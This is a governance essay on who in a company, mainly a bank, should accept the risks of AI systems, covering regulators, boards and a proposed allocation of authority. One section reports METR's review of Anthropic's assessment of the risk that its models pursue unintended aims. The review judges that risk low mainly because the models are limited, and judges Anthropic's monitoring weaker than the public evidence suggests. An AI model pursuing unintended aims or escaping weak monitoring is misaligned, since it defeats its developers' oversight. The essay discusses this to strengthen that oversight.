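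Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing*, a summary of a 2024 speech by Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England, reports that only a third of firms in a survey said they completely understood the AI they had implemented. An executive can accept a risk responsibly without understanding the whole model, but must know the largest loss the model could cause and how to stop it.

### Why the chief risk officer shouldn't sign

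The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, describes the usual division of risk management in its *Three Lines Model* (2020). Business managers are the first line, because they run the process and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they advise, monitor and challenge those managers. Internal audit is the third line. It checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and answers to the board.

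At the bank that refused the bakery's loan, the chief risk officer signed the risk acceptance. This has some appeal because she earns nothing from the launch and can compare its risk with the bank's other risks. If the system turns out to refuse 35 sound firms in every 1,000 instead of the 20 she accepted, her staff should report this and press the head of lending to stop the system. But doing so would expose her own misjudgement, and the head of lending could reply that she had approved the system.

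She may also be too cautious. If she takes the blame for losses and gets no credit for savings, she has a reason to refuse risks that would benefit both the bank and its customers. Business managers may then describe their systems as low-risk to avoid her.

A chief risk officer who can block a launch is partly responsible for every launch she allows, even if she doesn't sign the acceptance. She should answer for whether the assessment was honest and complete, and whether the risk was within the board's limits. The head of lending should answer for whether the benefit justified the risk. The chief risk officer could still be embarrassed by an error her staff missed, but she would have less reason to defend the launch itself than if she had accepted the risk herself.

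Internal auditors shouldn't accept the risk either. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' global standards, a chief auditor who believes management has accepted too much risk must raise it with senior executives and, if that fails, with the board. Management remains responsible for resolving the risk.

### Committees and shared ownership

A committee can bring together people who know the customers, the model and the law. But if the lender's committee meets every 20 working days, the shared fault could cause 800 errors between meetings. Each member may also assume that someone else has looked closely at the risk.

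*Deconstructing the Myth of the AI Risk Owner* (Minard and Mellendorf, 2026) quotes a comment from a webinar with financial services leaders: "We have an AI committee, but no one wants to sign off on risk." Minard and Mellendorf work for Crowe, a consultancy that sells advice on AI governance, and they argue that appointing a single owner for AI risk is a mistake. A chatbot may involve customer service, data scientists, engineers and compliance staff, and when it fails, the cause is often a handover that each group thought was another's responsibility. They would make the business unit responsible for whether the AI performs well and suits its use, the technology team for testing and monitoring, compliance or legal staff for fairness reviews, and the risk team for tracking incidents.

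One person can't manage every AI risk in a large company, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular system goes ahead once all the teams involved have reported. A company can have a different signatory for each use of AI, as One NZ does with the named owners of its agents, without having one executive who owns all AI risk. A committee can then advise the signatory and record any objections.

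Minard and Mellendorf also warn that governance becomes a "blocker" if everyone can stop a system. Excessive blocking is a bigger danger for launches than for emergency stops, because a launch that needs nine departments' consent may never happen. The company should therefore let many people stop a running system but let only a few block a launch.

### The US guidance on model risk

US bank regulators care more about how good a challenge is than about which department it comes from. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued their current guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), with the OCC and the FDIC to replace SR 11-7, which banks had used since 2011.

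Its central idea is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change. A junior analyst who finds a flaw in a credit score may have the expertise and independence, but her challenge isn't effective if the head of lending can ignore it. This is roughly what happened at the bakery's bank, which went ahead with the launch even though a trial had revealed the flaw.

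The agencies also recommend clear roles, with named individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life. Banks should watch for conflicts of interest, such as between a model's developers and its validators. Internal audit should judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, generally without repeating the validation. Good records help a bank track recommendations, the responses to them and exceptions, such as a model still in use past its review date. If the list of exceptions grows, the board can see that temporary permissions may be becoming permanent.

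Banks generally validate a model before they first use it, but the agencies accept that an urgent need may not leave time for this. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people involved about them, and set controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. For example, a bank facing a new kind of fraud might use an unvalidated model to flag payments for staff but not to block them. Using a model before validating it is a form of risk acceptance, so the bank should have someone sign for the decision and set an end date for it.

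SR 26-2 has large gaps. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and exclude generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) notes that bankers have to work out on their own how to handle many of the concerns about AI agents. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, but regulators can act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

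In April, the OCC announced that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

The OCC has meanwhile filled part of the gap by itself with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a November 4 bulletin that introduced a framework for examiners who assess banks' AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI in general. Under the framework, the strength of controls depends on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

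The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for it. This favours having the executive who already answers for credit or payments accept the AI risk there. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework suggests that a bank may name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, and give someone authority to approve it at important stages. None of this is enforceable either.

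State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

### Personal responsibility in the UK

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, makes named executives personally responsible. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can take action against that manager, but they have to prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

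In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new IT platform, which disrupted services for many customers. The regulator found that he hadn't made sure TSB obtained enough assurance that its supplier was ready. The case didn't involve AI, but an executive who buys an AI system depends on the same kind of assurance.

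The authority's rules on model risk, known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own approved models to calculate how much capital they need. Each bank should give a senior manager overall responsibility for its system for managing model risk, but business, risk and control staff keep their responsibilities for individual models. One executive can therefore be responsible for the system while another accepts the risk of a particular lending model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion of how these rules apply to generative AI, including the prompts that instruct a model.

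The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't plan to write rules specifically for AI, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which advises firms to be able to show how their AI governance works in practice. In a speech quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), the FCA's chief executive said that "accountability for regulated activities and outcomes must remain clear".

What counts as "reasonable steps" with AI is less clear. In a 2024 speech, Breeden hinted at possible guidance but did not promise any. Personal liability gives executives a strong reason to ask questions before they sign. It may also encourage them to collect documents that would protect them in an investigation, whether or not those documents make the system safer. A test with planted errors would both help protect them and make the system safer.

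The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is much less specific. Its Govern 2.3 provision makes an organisation's executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. A company could meet this by declaring its executive team responsible, without specifying who has to sign.

### Regulators' doubts about the human in the loop

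Some regulators doubt that people can check every AI output, so they now want executives to answer for the whole process. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, considered overall accountability more important than checking each output.

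Breeden made a similar argument at a European Central Bank forum at the end of June. She doubted that a person could be in the loop for every action an agent takes, and said that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks may be needed", as quoted by Banking Exchange. Seers (2026) described her speech as a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules could deal with AI.

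Breeden's main concern in *Agents of change* (2026) was the speed of AI progress. She said that by 2024 the length of software tasks that the latest AI models could complete was doubling about every four months, which amounts to eightfold growth in a year. A company that accepts a risk for twelve months and lets its supplier update the model freely could end up with a far more capable system than the one its executive assessed.

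The FSB has since issued final guidance on this, after consulting in June on twelve sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reports that the first four concern governance across the whole organisation. In slides from July, the FSB (2026) described the practices as a reference mainly for boards and senior managers, not as an international standard. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reported in October that, under the final version, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers in advance for when an agent must seek human approval.

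This approach makes sense for reviewers who approve nearly everything they see. But an executive's responsibility for a whole process can also be a formality. An executive who sees only a green light on a monthly dashboard knows no more about the errors than a loan officer who approves loans without opening the files.

### What the board has to do

The board decides how much risk the company may take and checks whether executives stay within that limit. It shouldn't normally sign the risk acceptance for each AI system, because directors would then be overseeing their own decisions. The workload would also be heavy. If a company has 200 AI systems and renews each acceptance every six months, a board that meets eight times a year would face 50 acceptances per meeting.

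Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts have set a minimum duty of oversight for directors in a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996. Directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting on important risks, or if they have one and deliberately ignore what it reveals. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people, alleging that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, even though the company had to follow food safety rules and managers dealt with inspections. The board of a lender that relies on AI would fail in a comparable way if it never asked whether the system breaks discrimination law.

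*Caremark* claims are hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith rather than poor judgement, and the claims usually concern breaches of the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable under *Caremark* for misjudging a business risk. Directors who receive honest reports on an AI system and tolerate too many errors that break no law are therefore probably safe from a *Caremark* claim. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the same court held that company officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

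South Africa's King V code, which applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later, covers risk and technology more directly. Under the code, the governing body sets the direction and oversees the results, while management does the work. Like its predecessors, King V is a code of good governance rather than a statute.

Besides a list of AI projects, the board should see the total of all accepted risks compared with its limit, the acceptances that have expired, and every case where an executive overruled the chief risk officer. Some of this should come directly from the chief risk officer and internal audit, because executives who want to keep a system running may leave out bad news. The board should decide on an individual risk only when the proposed risk exceeds its limit, since only the board may change that limit.

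### Anthropic and an outside reviewer

Companies that develop AI face the same problem with much larger possible losses. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this judgement in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

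METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

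An executive who read only the two conclusions would think an expert had confirmed the company's assessment, but wouldn't know why the risk was low. That reason determines how long the company should accept the risk. If the risk is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low with the next model. If it is low because the current model can't do much damage, the company has to reassess it whenever a model becomes more capable.

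METR has the expertise for effective challenge and considerable independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. METR's authority is weaker, because it can publish criticism that customers and regulators will read but can't hold back a model. Its criticism can change a launch only if someone inside the company has the power to delay the launch and a duty to answer METR's objections in writing.

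Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the auditors will check. The deadlines put voluntary commitments into practice. The executive responsible for launching models could easily ignore an auditor who reports to no one else, so it would help if the auditor could also report to the board.

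### A proposed allocation

The table below is a proposal, not taken from any law or standard, for how the consumer lender could assign risk acceptance. The board's limits are the same as before, and losses include those that customers bear.

| Risk after safeguards | Average yearly loss | Largest single loss | Who accepts it | Who reviews it first | Longest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Up to €20,000 | Up to €50,000 | Manager of the process | Risk team, for a sample of cases | 12 months |
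| Medium | Up to €100,000 | Up to €250,000 | Manager of the product, such as car loans | Risk team | 12 months |
| High | Up to €500,000 | Up to €1 million | Head of lending | Chief risk officer, using the chief AI officer's test results | 6 months |
| Above the board's limits | More than €500,000 | More than €1 million | Nobody, unless the board changes its limits | Chief executive, chief risk officer and an outside reviewer | 3 months |
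| Unlawful, or with no upper limit on the loss | Any | Any | Nobody | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A system belongs in the highest row that either of its losses reaches. Any system that could seriously harm a single person should also move up one level, because money is a poor measure of harms such as a family losing its home.

The lender's small-loan system shows why both columns matter. Its average loss is within the board's limit, but the head of lending can't accept the risk while the shared fault could cost €2 million. She can accept it once the lender can detect that fault early through monitoring, with the cap on decisions still in place.

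The chief risk officer has to keep a running total of the risk that managers accept. If six product managers each accept an average loss of €100,000, none has exceeded their authority, but their €600,000 total exceeds the board's limit by €100,000. If five of their systems use the same credit records, one corrupted feed could also cost up to €1.25 million. The chief risk officer should be able to block any new acceptance that would take the total over a limit, and should treat systems that share a likely cause of failure as one risk. This also prevents a manager from dividing a large system into several small ones to avoid needing senior approval.

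When the head of lending and the chief risk officer disagree, the lender could follow these steps:

1. The system does not launch while they disagree. If it is already running and the dispute is about a new danger, the part in dispute stops.
2. Within five working days, each of them writes down the estimate they disagree about and what evidence would change their mind.
3. If a quick test could settle the question, the chief AI officer's team runs it and the chief risk officer's staff check the result.
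4. If they still disagree, the chief executive decides within another ten working days. A chief executive who overrules the chief risk officer becomes the signatory and has to give reasons.
5. The chief risk officer reports the decision to the board's risk committee before the launch.

As an exception to the chief executive's power, the risk committee should decide disputes about whether the risk exceeds the board's limits. Otherwise the chief executive could in effect raise the limits by choosing the more optimistic estimate. The committee should also decide disputes about systems whose main sponsor is the chief executive.

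These steps will delay some good systems by several weeks. If a system would save the lender €1 million a year, each week of delay costs about €19,000. That is reasonable when the dispute is over a possible loss of €2 million, but not when it is over €20,000, so disputes about low and medium risks need a shorter route. The head of lending could settle them in a day, as long as the risk team can appeal to the chief risk officer.

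A company with 20 employees won't have most of these executives. Its owner can accept the risk because she bears the company's losses, but she doesn't bear her customers' losses and has nobody independent to challenge her. She could pay an outside specialist to test the system before launch and give customers an easy way to complain to her directly.
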